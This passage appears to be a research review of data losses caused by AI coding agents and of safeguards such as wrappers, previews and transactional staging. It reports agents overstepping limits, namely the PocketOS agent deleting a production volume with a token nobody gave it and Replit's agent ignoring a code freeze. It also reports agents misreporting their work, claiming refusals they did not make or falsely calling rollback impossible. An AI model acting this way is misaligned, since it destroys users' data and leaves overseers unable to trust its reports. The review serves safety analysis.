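*From Interaction to Impact*, now two years old, contains the most direct test of models' judgement. Five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, received the screens from a phone action as text or images and put the action in one of five categories of reversibility, from "instantly reversible" to "irreversible without external actions". Across 1,439 recorded actions, the models chose the same category as human annotators 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt.

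These scores are hard to interpret because the first two annotators agreed on only 55.5% of the actions, and a third settled the rest. About 60% of the recordings also showed browsing or searching, so a model could get many of them right without understanding the harder cases. GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as having a significant impact even though the history was already empty, which suggests that it based its rating on the type of action and not on its effect.

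People can't always tell in advance which actions can be undone either. In *WebGuard* (2025), annotators rated the risk of nearly 5,000 actions on websites and sometimes had to carry out an action before they could settle on a label. The dataset's high-risk category also combines irreversible actions with legal, financial and ethical risks, so a model's score on it wouldn't separately measure how well the model recognizes irreversible actions.

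A newer study by El Hamraoui and colleagues comes close to testing this. Their system helps an agent recover after it has strayed from its task. In one step, a small language model reads the tools' documentation and sorts the agent's writes into reversible and irreversible. Training raised Granite 3.3 2B's score on this step from 0.72 to 0.78, compared with a rise from 0.53 to 0.90 for listing what the agent had done. Another language model assigned these scores based on how plausible and well grounded the answers were, and El Hamraoui and colleagues warn that it may not detect made-up undo commands. The sorting did not affect their recovery results, because those covered only cases where the agent had made no writes.

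*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on people and a program, not the model, to judge whether an action can be undone. People write down in advance which tool calls reverse or compensate for which others. Before each write, the program looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores somewhat lower, and an effect on the outside world scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the write if that score is below 0.80.

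Kang and colleagues tested this with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, while gpt-oss-120B's score fell by 0.24 on shop tasks. The program often blocked returns and exchanges in the shop, although customers may legitimately ask for both.

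In another airline test, Kang and colleagues removed every rule except those for exact inverses. That left none for the airline, so the program blocked nearly all writes, yet the model still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. So the benefit may have come from stopping a weak model from acting at all. Nobody executed the proposed undo sequences or checked whether the blocked calls would have caused harm, so the results don't show that the reversibility scores were right.

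There is somewhat better evidence on whether agents can undo their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes tests in which an agent had to revert its own changes after a long session without disturbing the user's. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.18 for reverting perfectly and 0.53 for preserving the user's work, compared with 0.01 and 0.08 for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.5 scored 0.52 and 0.57, according to a summary of OpenAI's card for that model by bayesiansapien (2026). OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. These tests measure what agents do, which is an imperfect guide to what they know, because an agent that knew how to reverse each of its edits could still fail if it had lost track of them.

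Knowing that an action is permanent helps only if the agent considers this before acting. In LIMBO, agents were about as likely to repeat an irreversible write without checking as a reversible one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

No published test seems to measure whether current models can predict what it would take to undo a shell, S3, Git or database command before they run it. A test could give an agent the same deletion in S3 buckets with versioning on, off and suspended, and ask how likely the object is to be recoverable. The experimenter would then attempt the recovery and check whether it restored the old object and preserved anything other people had written since. An agent that always answered "irreversible" would never lose data, so the score would also have to count the safe deletions it refused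 to make.

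## Data losses caused by agents, and how far wrong beliefs about tools explain them

In most of the well-documented data losses, the agent seems to have expected its command to delete much less than it did. But in two of the best-known cases, the agent was also ignoring an instruction or using a credential that nobody had offered it, so its action would have been unacceptable even if it had understood the tool correctly. Nearly all the details come from the people who lost the data, and outsiders have rarely been able to check them.

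### The files behind 614 junctions

In September 2026, a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the agent's instructions were to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of its eleven jobs went well, and the last was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called a mirror.

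Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, the Windows entries that make one folder appear inside another, and these led to the developer's live files. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files they led to. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. By the developer's count, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and the other 48,218 to the live project.

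The deletion also reached the project's `.git` folder, where it destroyed the stored file contents but left the index. Git could therefore still list thousands of filenames but not restore the files. The developer had no current copy on a remote server, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The coverage, including TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, is based on a single Reddit post that has since disappeared.

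The agent's job included deleting the old mirror, but it had no authority to delete the originals, and nothing suggests that it meant to. That leaves a wrong belief about either the tool or the folder. The agent may not have known that its script would follow junctions, or it may have known but not thought of it. It may also not have known that the mirror contained junctions, although a directory listing would have shown them.

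We can't tell from the news reports which of these it was, and no one seems to have published a test that repeats the task with and without a note about the junctions. This was probably not the only such mistake, since yurukusa, a developer who collects these reports, lists an earlier case in which Claude followed a junction and deleted a user's entire home directory.

### Commands that changed on the way to the shell

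The Mythic Society in Bengaluru, India, photographs and catalogues ancient inscriptions, temples and coins. In July 2026, the project's director asked Claude Code, running the model Fable 5, to clear an application's cache in a Linux environment on a Windows machine. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog post that draws on the director's GitHub report, reproduces the command. In shortened form, it was:

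```
find tmp -name "*ache*" -exec sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*" _ {} \;
```

`find` was supposed to pass each cache folder to an inner shell, which would replace `$1` with the folder's name. But the inner command was in double quotes, so the outer shell replaced `$1` first, and there the variable was empty. The inner shell received `rm -rf ""/*`, which deletes everything it can reach from the root folder. That included the Windows C: and D: drives, because the Linux environment presents them as ordinary folders. The society lost about 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites. Recovery software found the filenames but no contents.

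Unlike in QuoteBench, where the second shell was hidden, the agent here wrote both layers itself, so it had all the facts about its environment. It either didn't know the quoting rule or failed to apply it. It is perhaps more likely that it failed to apply the rule, since the strongest models in QuoteBench usually quoted correctly once they knew about both shells.

The agent's attempts to stop the deletion also suggest that it had not expected to delete the whole machine. When it noticed that files were disappearing, it tried to kill the process and shut down the Linux environment, but Claude Code's safety classifier blocked its attempts twice. The deletion continued for about four minutes, until the director shut the environment down by hand.

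Quoting errors have caused similar losses on Windows. Gizmochina (2026) reports that a user asked OpenAI's Codex for a PowerShell script to remove Python's cache folders, and the script emptied the F: drive, including project files. The script called the older Windows command prompt, `cmd`, from PowerShell and put backslashes before the inner quotation marks to escape them. PowerShell treats a backslash as an ordinary character, so the quotation mark after it ends the string too early. `cmd` can then receive a lone backslash as the folder to delete, which means the root of the current drive.

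Users of Cursor, another coding agent, have described the same kind of fault on the company's forum. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the agent moved a project and then decided on its own to delete the empty folder left behind. The command deleted about 200 GB, and the user had to reinstall Windows. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, the agent tried to delete one temporary folder, and Windows recorded about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The agent received an error code and a message that the temporary folder still existed, and it misread this as a failed cleanup, although the error output already named folders at the root of the drive.

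Even a read-back can miss this kind of damage. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes a command that deleted a folder and then checked whether it was gone. The check could not detect that other files in the parent folder had disappeared too. The user recovered them from a network drive and a synchronised copy.

Docker, a company that sells sandboxes for agents, describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. Shells on Linux and macOS replace `~` with the path of the user's home directory, so the command applied to that directory instead of the folder.

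### Wrong beliefs about what was there

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed moving the files to a new folder instead. It ran `mkdir` to create the folder, but no folder appeared, and the agent went ahead with the moves. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the moves overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to reverse them failed.

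When the destination of a move doesn't exist, Windows can treat its name as a new filename. If an agent moves files A, B and C one after another to a missing folder called `new`, A becomes a file called `new`, B replaces it, and C replaces B, leaving only the contents of C. Whether Windows overwrites a file without asking depends on the command and its options, so the overwriting is less certain than the missing folder.

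The main error was a wrong belief about the state of the file system, because the same moves would have been harmless if the folder had existed. Knowing what a move does when the folder is missing might still have helped, by giving the agent a reason to check for it by listing the parent folder.

Two deletions of home directories in August 2026 also seem to have begun with a wrong belief about the state of the system. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that was backing up a Windows machine through a Unix-style shell, where the folder `C:\Users` appears as `/c/Users`. The agent apparently took this path for a backup that it had put in the wrong place, and ran `rm -rf` on the user's profile folder. It may have misidentified the folder because it didn't know how the shell writes Windows paths. The evidence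 is weak, because it consists of one Reddit post and a journalist's cautious reading of it.

In the second case, Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script that would give each of his agents its own folder in `/tmp` and clean up afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Claude Fable started a safety review of its own script, and the harness then switched to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. While testing the script, Opus 4.8 deleted 700 GB, including a week's work. The article attributes the loss to a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same variable name. If so, the agent was wrong about what the variable contained, not about what deletion does. The article also suggests that the switch to an older model contributed, but a single run can't show whether Fable would have avoided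 the mistake.

### PocketOS and the borrowed token

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it ran into a credential problem. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

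The agent needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests to a service. It searched for one and found it in an unrelated file, according to a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token allowed every operation in Railway's API. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.

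The volume held both the live customer database and the backups that Railway made available to PocketOS. The newest other backup was three months old, according to a copy of Crane's post on Readwise. Customers lost reservations, and Crane spent a day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the database, but later restored it, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware reported. Computing reported that the recovery took two days. Railway told Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*) that it keeps disaster backups as well as the ones its users can see. Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the customer got all its data back.

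A volume deleted in Railway's dashboard remained recoverable for 48 hours, while the API deleted it immediately. A person who had learned how deletion worked in the dashboard would therefore have had a wrong tool model of the same operation in the API. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, according to a summary on daily.dev.

The agent made two separate mistakes. It apparently believed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete, using a credential that nobody had offered it. If the volume had belonged only to staging, the live database would have survived, but the agent would still have acted without permission. If Crane had given the agent the token and asked it to delete the staging volume, and it had still picked this one, it would have taken the database offline because of the wrong belief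 alone.

There is strong evidence that the agent lacked authority, because Crane and Railway agree that it found the token on the user's machine, and its rules prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. There is moderate evidence that it held the wrong belief. The agent said so afterwards, and this fits the circumstances, since deleting the live database would have been an odd way to fix a credential in staging.

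### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds and runs software. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to go ahead without his approval. Fortune reported that the agent still ran commands that deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable, which is good evidence that the agent had no authority to do it. A wrong belief about the database's state may also have contributed. The agent later said it had panicked after some queries returned nothing, and it could have taken the empty results to mean that the database was already empty or broken. But the only evidence for this is the agent's own explanation, and such a belief wouldn't have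 excused ignoring the freeze.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. This error can't have caused the deletion, but it could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Likely cause | Strength of the evidence |
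|---|---|---|
| 614 junctions | A wrong belief about the script or the folder's contents, or a known rule not applied | Fairly strong that the agent expected a smaller deletion; weak on which error it made |
| Mythic Society | Quoting rule unknown or not applied | Strong if the published command is accurate |
| Windows quoting losses | Quoting rule unknown or not applied | Strong where users published the command |
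| Gemini CLI | Wrong belief that a folder existed | Fairly strong |
| Windows profile folder | Wrong belief about what a path referred to | Weak |
| 700 GB home directory | Wrong belief about a variable's value | Moderate |
| PocketOS | No authority, and a wrong belief about the volume | Strong for the first, moderate for the second |
| Replit | No authority, and possibly a wrong belief about the database | Strong for the first, weak for the second |

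In all of these cases, it is hard to tell whether the agent didn't know a rule or knew it and failed to apply it, because nobody reports having asked the model about the rule beforehand. Still, wrong beliefs of some kind seem to explain most of the cases in the table. In most of these, the agent could also have found the missing fact before acting, by listing a folder, printing a variable, or replacing `rm -rf` with `echo` to see which paths the shell would pass to `rm`. By contrast, no query can reveal a late commit in time.

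### What a confession is worth

The PocketOS agent's confession is the main evidence for what it believed. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging, hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume, and hadn't read Railway's documentation. This may all be true, but the agent wrote it after Crane had asked for an explanation, when the conversation already included the loss and the rules the agent had broken. Another language model that had taken no part in the deletion could have written the same confession from the same conversation.

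The confession also closely follows the wording of the agent's rules. It first quotes an instruction never to guess, then describes the mistake as guessing. If the instruction had been never to hurry, the agent might well have confessed to hurrying. Live Science adds that AI agents can be sycophantic, so an apologetic explanation may reflect what a furious user seems to want.

Several agents' accounts were wrong on points that people could check. According to *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, a discussion of a post by anuraag2601, Gemini CLI told Gupta that the moves had sent his files to "an unknown location", but the incident record describes files that overwrote one another. The agent that deleted the Windows profile folder replied "Sorry, typo", although it had apparently typed the path it intended and misunderstood what was there. The PocketOS agent called its deletion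 irreversible, but Railway reversed it. An agent's account of what it had expected earlier deserves even less trust, because there is usually no record to compare it with. Agents' reports of success also call for caution, since in LIMBO they usually left out the duplicates.

An explanation is more useful when readers can check it against the log. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a deletion on a user's Mac, which was that the command listed three project folders followed by `~/`, the home directory. Anyone with the log can confirm this, but not Claude's further claim that the last item was accidental.

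What an agent wrote or did before it knew the outcome is better evidence of what it believed. Where no such record exists, an experimenter could restore the conversation to the moment before the command and ask many fresh copies of the model to list what the command will delete. If most listed only the old mirror, the experimenter could reasonably conclude that the original agent had expected the same. The question might make the copies more careful than the original, so some should continue the task without being asked.

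A similar experiment could test confessions by adding a proper check to the log before the deletion and then asking the agent to explain itself. If it still confessed to not having checked, its confessions would be very weak evidence. Nobody seems to have run either experiment after any of these incidents.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

News reports aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because they don't include the number of times an agent could have caused a loss. Suppose the press covered 20 losses in a year. That would be one publicised loss per 5,000 deletion commands if agents ran 100,000 that year, or one per 50 million if they ran a billion.

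The number of losses is uncertain too. Developers have little reason to report a folder they quickly restored from a backup, and are more likely to report an agent that wiped a drive and apologised for it. One event can also produce many reports, as the junction case did.

Publicity also affects the mix of causes seen in reported cases. A missing drive is obvious, but a customer may never notice a duplicate charge, and a report that combines March and April figures may look normal. Wrong beliefs about deletion could therefore be involved in most publicised losses without being involved in most harmful tool errors.

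Companies that sell sandboxes or backups have an interest in making agents look dangerous, so an independent count would be valuable. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor come closest, but neither measures how often agents fail. The AI Incident Database groups similar cases under the earliest one as "variants", so one entry can cover several events. The OECD's monitor collects cases automatically from the news. One of its entries, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, has an AI-generated summary that lists significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery.

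The companies that make agents can better calculate a rate of data loss, because they receive complaints and may know how many commands their software runs. In a reply to *Critical incident*, a user's report of a deleted Documents folder, Cursor said it was tracking similar reports internally, including ones about quoting on Windows. It gave no number, and no maker of a coding agent seems to have published the share of deletion commands that destroy something the user wanted to keep.

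## Training, documentation, wrappers and transactions as remedies

To prevent such losses, developers can improve what an agent knows, give it better information while it works, or limit the damage when it is wrong. Prediction training improves the agent's knowledge and raised a Qwen model's scores on seven agent benchmarks. But most developers can't retrain the model they use, so they have to work with the documentation, tools and harness.

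### Better documentation

Tool documentation for agents rarely covers what happens after a failure. *DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of 24,955 tools in 14 collections and identified 17 kinds of information. All 14 collections give each tool's name and purpose, but only two describe restrictions on when or how to call it. None of the 17 kinds covers atomicity or whether a call is safe to repeat.

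Lu and colleagues then added or removed one kind of information at a time in a simulated office. This changed the task success rate by 6.3 percentage points on average, but the direction often depended on the model. For example, removing the labels that mark inputs as optional lowered the scores of GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's by 7.5 points. Adding restrictions on calls, the kind of information closest to a tool contract, raised GPT-4o's success rate by 0.75 to 11.25 points in three areas of office work.

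Because no fixed format suited every model, the researchers built DocsChisel, which adapts documentation to a particular agent. It runs the agent on practice tasks with known answers, then uses a language model to identify failures the documentation may have caused and revise the documentation. After up to five rounds, the system keeps the version that worked best on a separate set of tasks. On new tasks, agents' success rates were on average 96% higher, in relative terms, than with the original documentation. The gain was especially large in areas where agents had rarely succeeded before.

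The result also depended heavily on which model revised the documentation. A GPT-4o agent completed 56% of data analysis tasks when Claude Haiku 4.5 revised it, 36% when GLM-5 did, and 21% when GPT-4o did. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) describes a model trained to revise documentation, which improves descriptions of unfamiliar tools without running the tools.

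These experiments measure success at ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether better documentation helps an agent recover from a lost reply. LIMBO provides some evidence that it can, since agents created fewer duplicates when they had notes on how long each service's queries lag.

### Learning a tool by trying it

An agent can also learn what a tool does by using it. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by hiding the names and descriptions of simple functions, such as ones that fetch the weather or calculate the area of a polygon. In the paper's method, the agent attempts the task, an editing model reads the record and describes what each tool seems to do, and the agent tries again with the new descriptions. When GPT-5 started with only meaningless function names, it completed 80% of the tasks this way, compared with 44% using an earlier method that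 tests each tool separately.

The gains were smaller when the tools were harder to describe. In the chess tasks below, GPT-5 had to pick the best of several chess programs at each move, and in the search tasks it had to answer questions by combining several search tools.

| GPT-5's score | Without documentation | After learning by trial | With full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs for different stages of the game | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
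| Chess programs of different strengths | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Search tools for separate subjects | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| The same, plus a general search tool | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

In the second row, full documentation would identify the strongest program. The agent struggled to work this out from the results of its games, although its playing strength improved somewhat more than the score indicates.

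All of these tools are harmless to try, unlike a command that deletes a database. Trying such a command on a disposable copy of the data would be safer, but a few trials would still be unlikely to reveal a rare failure.

### Previews before a change

A tool can also show the agent what a change would do before making it. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, propose tools that can search for the right item, resolve unclear matches, preview a change, carry it out, verify the result and suggest how to recover from an error. To report a broken coffee machine at the "downtown branch", an agent would first find out which branch that is, then check a draft of the repair ticket before creating it. Tools that change data require an idempotency key, and repeating a request with the same key within 24 hours returns the first result.

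Pan and Hou tested the design in a business system with 85 tools. On 50 tasks, an agent using MiniMax-M2.7 succeeded 32 times with conventional tools and 44 times with the new ones. Errors from invented or wrong identifiers fell from 14 to 2. This drop equals the rise in successes, so most of the benefit may have come from finding the right branch or person. Only 25 of the 85 tools offered a preview, and the experiment did not test previews separately.

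The paper gives conflicting figures for time and text processed. Its main comparison shows the average time rising from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds and the text processed rising by 37%, but a later table reports net savings per task in both.

Agents also have to make good use of a preview, which the older models that Qian and colleagues tested often failed to do.

### Checking before every retry

Developers can put the check in a wrapper, like the protective layer Li tested in LIMBO, instead of relying on the agent to run it. Mansoor and colleagues proposed that design.

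1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply clearly indicates success or failure, the wrapper passes this on to the agent.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and then checks whether the intended result exists. For a request to activate a customer's account, it checks that the account's status is active and that the activation date is filled in.
4. If the result exists, the wrapper reports success. If the result is missing, it sends the request again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, it goes back to step 2, as long as it has attempts left.
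5. When it runs out of attempts, it reports failure.

The check should be able to return an inconclusive result for eventually consistent services, where a missing record may only be late. It also has to look at a record's contents, because an invoice may exist but lack its amount.

After the last retry, the published pseudocode reports failure without reading the reply, even if the retry worked. The experiments allowed only one retry, so this flaw would have affected every retry if the software had followed the pseudocode exactly.

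Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. One was to activate a customer and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times. At the high fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the request was sent, and other faults were also common.

| Task and fault level | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper | Duplicates without wrapper | Duplicates with wrapper |
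|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The reductions in duplicates are large, but the comparison favours the wrapper because the agent without it was told to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The strongest models in LIMBO usually checked without a wrapper, so they would probably gain less. Mansoor and colleagues call all six reductions significant, although the first two narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. On the customer task at the high fault level, the wrapped agent was scored as successful in every run but produced duplicates in 20% of them, so a run could evidently count as a success despite a duplicate.

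In a separate run of the customer task at the medium fault level, they compared the full wrapper with one that checks but never retries. The version without retries succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%. The full wrapper succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%, while an agent that retried blindly succeeded in 58% and produced duplicates in 42%. The difference between the two wrappers may be due to chance, but the results suggest that most of the benefit came from checking. Neither wrapper can detect a late commit, the weakness that LIMBO exposed.

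### Holding effects back until the task is complete

The wrapper handles one call at a time, but many tasks involve several changes that belong together. *GoEX* (2024) proposed letting people check a language model's actions after it has carried them out. Its runtime would undo mistakes where possible and limit the damage from the rest. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied an older database method, the saga, to groups of agents that plan together. In a saga, each step has a compensating action that runs if a later step fails. *SagaLLM* also added independent checks of the agents' work. The more recent systems Cordon and Atomix can also hold back some effects until the whole task is ready.

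Suppose an agent has to correct the shop's sales for April. It edits `summary.txt`, changes the sales row in a database from 100 to 120, and emails the new figure to the accountant. A final check then shows that the correct figure is 125, so the software has to cancel all three actions.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which the agent edits a private copy of the workspace. If the agent edits `summary.txt` and reads it again, it sees its own edit, but other people still see the old file. If it sends an email, Cordon holds the email in an outbox with its recipient and an idempotency key. If a check then fails, Cordon discards the copy and cancels the email, so nothing has changed outside the system.

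If the check passes, Cordon first records everything it is about to do, then updates the real files and releases the email. After a crash, it uses this record to finish updating the files or to restore the old ones. The paper doesn't discuss database rows separately. If the database were a SQLite file in the workspace, Cordon would copy it with the other files, but an update to a remote database would presumably have to wait in the outbox.

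*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) makes most reversible changes immediately and stores the information needed to reverse them, so the file and the row change as soon as the agent makes the calls. It holds back the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. When the check fails, it undoes the changes in reverse order, first changing the row from 120 back to 100 and then restoring the file, and discards the email. Developers can also have it hold back local file edits.

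Before Atomix commits a transaction, the developer's software has to seal it, after which the agent can't add more actions. Atomix then waits for all earlier work on the same file or row to finish. If another transaction has since changed something the agent read, Atomix cancels the agent's transaction and retries it with the new data.

| Effect | In Cordon | In Atomix | Once others can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
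| File edit | Held back in a copy | Made at once and restored if cancelled, or held back | Software can restore the old contents if nobody has used or changed the file |
| Row update | Held back if the database file is in the workspace | Made at once, with the old value written back if cancelled | Software can restore the old value, but can only compensate if someone has acted on the new one |
| Email | Held back | Held back | The agent can only send a correction |

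The difference matters if a purchasing program reads the row and orders stock before Atomix changes it back. Atomix can coordinate only the agents that use it, so it can't control what other programs read. Keeping a database transaction open until the end of the task would hide the new figure, but it might also prevent other users from changing the row until then.

Neither system removes the ambiguous outcome, because the email must eventually go out and the mail server's reply can get lost. Cordon resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If a transaction includes two emails and the second fails, the first has already gone. Atomix records this as a partial commit, because no software outside the mail services can make two separate emails atomic.

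### What staging achieves and what it costs

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with GPT-4.1 on 30 simulated customer service tasks for a shop, with a 30% chance of a fault at each call. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. With six alternatives, including sagas and no protection, it completed between 0% and 7%. But a simpler method, which restores a saved state of the workflow and runs it again, reached 53%, which was not significantly lower than the Atomix result.

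Atomix had a clearer advantage over restoring and rerunning the workflow when tasks sent emails. In 500 trials where a task failed and its email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none. Restoring and rerunning sent 200, and sagas sent 400, because a compensating action can't recall an email. Two other methods that hold emails back also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. All the methods sent the emails that should have gone out.

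The benefit also depends on the type of fault. When the only fault was a lost reply after the change had taken effect, Atomix completed 63% of tasks and the unprotected agent 30%. When the only fault was silent duplicate delivery, Atomix completed 67% and the unprotected agent 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Atomix itself adds only about eight microseconds to each call. The larger burdens are writing the tool descriptions and waiting when several agents need the same data.

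Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks designed to end in a forbidden action, such as leaking a password or deleting too many files. The unprotected agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45. Protections modelled on existing methods stopped 14 of them, and Cordon stopped all 45. The perfect score is less surprising because the tasks mostly tested whether the software enforced a policy, and Chen and colleagues designed them around the kinds of evidence that Cordon collects.

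The mass deletions are more relevant to misunderstood tools. Cordon ran the cleanup command in the copy, counted the deleted files, and cancelled the change because the number exceeded a limit. A similar check might have saved the files behind the 614 junctions, although the prototype's file system works on Linux and macOS but not Windows.

Cordon was also better than Git at restoring a workspace. Across 15 trials, it took a median of 4 milliseconds to cancel a failed step, and the agent could continue correctly every time. With `git restore`, a median of 73 differences remained and the agent could never continue. A hard reset followed by `git clean` worked in 12 of the 15 trials and failed when file permissions had changed.

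The average time for the 45 tasks, including the wait for approval, rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved every request. It fell to 23.6 seconds when the person rejected risky ones, because those tasks ended early. Success on ordinary tasks barely changed. But Cordon copies the workspace to run a command, so commands take longer to start in a large project. To save time, it leaves some folders out of its snapshots, including `.git`, so it may protect a project's Git history less well than its files.

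### Keeping failed attempts out of the agent's memory

A failed step can also mislead the agent by leaving wrong results in its working folder or its conversation. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by treating each round of exploring the data, running code and checking the result as a transaction. If the check fails, the system discards the files from that round and keeps the attempt out of the agent's memory, passing on only feedback for the next try.

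The full system scored 90.0 on questions about environmental data, compared with 78.3 when failed steps could change the folder and the memory. Across all six subjects in the benchmark, it scored 74.6, against 64.0 for Claude Code running the same Qwen model. It averaged 23 coding steps per task, compared with nine for Claude Code.

An agent can safely discard a failed analysis because the analysis affects only the agent's own files, but forgetting a payment that appeared to fail would be dangerous because it may have gone through. For actions outside the workspace, the system would have to discard the faulty reasoning but keep a record of every request it had sent, including each request's idempotency key. Sun and colleagues propose such keys and logs, but their experiments cover only data analysis.

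### Who describes the tools

Atomix can't hold back an email unless somebody has labelled the email tool as irreversible. The wrapper by Mansoor and colleagues needs a check written for each task, and Cordon needs a list of what each tool reads, writes and sends. A sceptic could object that these systems only move the problem, because whoever writes the label, check or list now has to understand the tool.

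Mohammadi and colleagues measured what happens when that person makes a mistake, with 200 trials for each kind of error.

| Error in the description | Result |
|---|---|
| It lists more data than the tool uses | No harm, but other agents may wait unnecessarily |
| It lists less data than the tool uses | 66 conflicting changes |
| It puts an effect in the wrong class | 17 irreversible effects escaped |
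| It leaves out the compensation | 35 effects escaped, with an alert to the operator |

The objection is partly right. These systems can fail without warning when a tool's description is wrong, and one bad description affects every agent that uses the tool. The errors in MCP's hints suggest this will happen in practice.

However, it is easier to get a description right once than to rely on an agent to apply the rule at every call. Other people can review the description, and developers can test it by causing a failure on purpose. The descriptions for the 20 tools in Atomix's prototype average only 17 lines of code. For tools without a description, cautious defaults like MCP's avoid the most serious errors but lead to more requests for approval.

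For local files, software can avoid much of the problem by observing what a command does. Cordon runs `rm` in a copy of the workspace and lists the missing files, so nobody has to specify beforehand what the command deletes. This is especially useful for a shell, where one tool can run thousands of different commands. It doesn't work for a payment or an email, because the copy doesn't include the bank or the recipient.

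Another partial solution is to work out from a tool's code how reversible its actions are. In L3M, a harness built at Amazon (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026), each tool can use only certain kinds of operation, such as writing files or pushing to Git. People declare how far each kind can be undone, and the harness treats a tool as only as reversible as its least reversible operation. A developer can label a tool as less reversible than this, but if they label it as more reversible, the harness will not start.

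One declaration about file writes covers every tool that writes files, so people have fewer descriptions to get right. The declarations can still be wrong, and a shell command could do almost anything, so L3M reviews every shell call by default. It lets an agent push to Git without review if a person has approved the destination, even though the push can't be undone.

A correct description doesn't make the agent's action correct either. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, Atomix committed all 22 changes that were technically valid but wrong for the task. It blocked all 22 once the researchers added a check for that kind of mistake. In the April example, Atomix would have saved the wrong sales figure and sent the email unless someone had written a check comparing the figure with its source.
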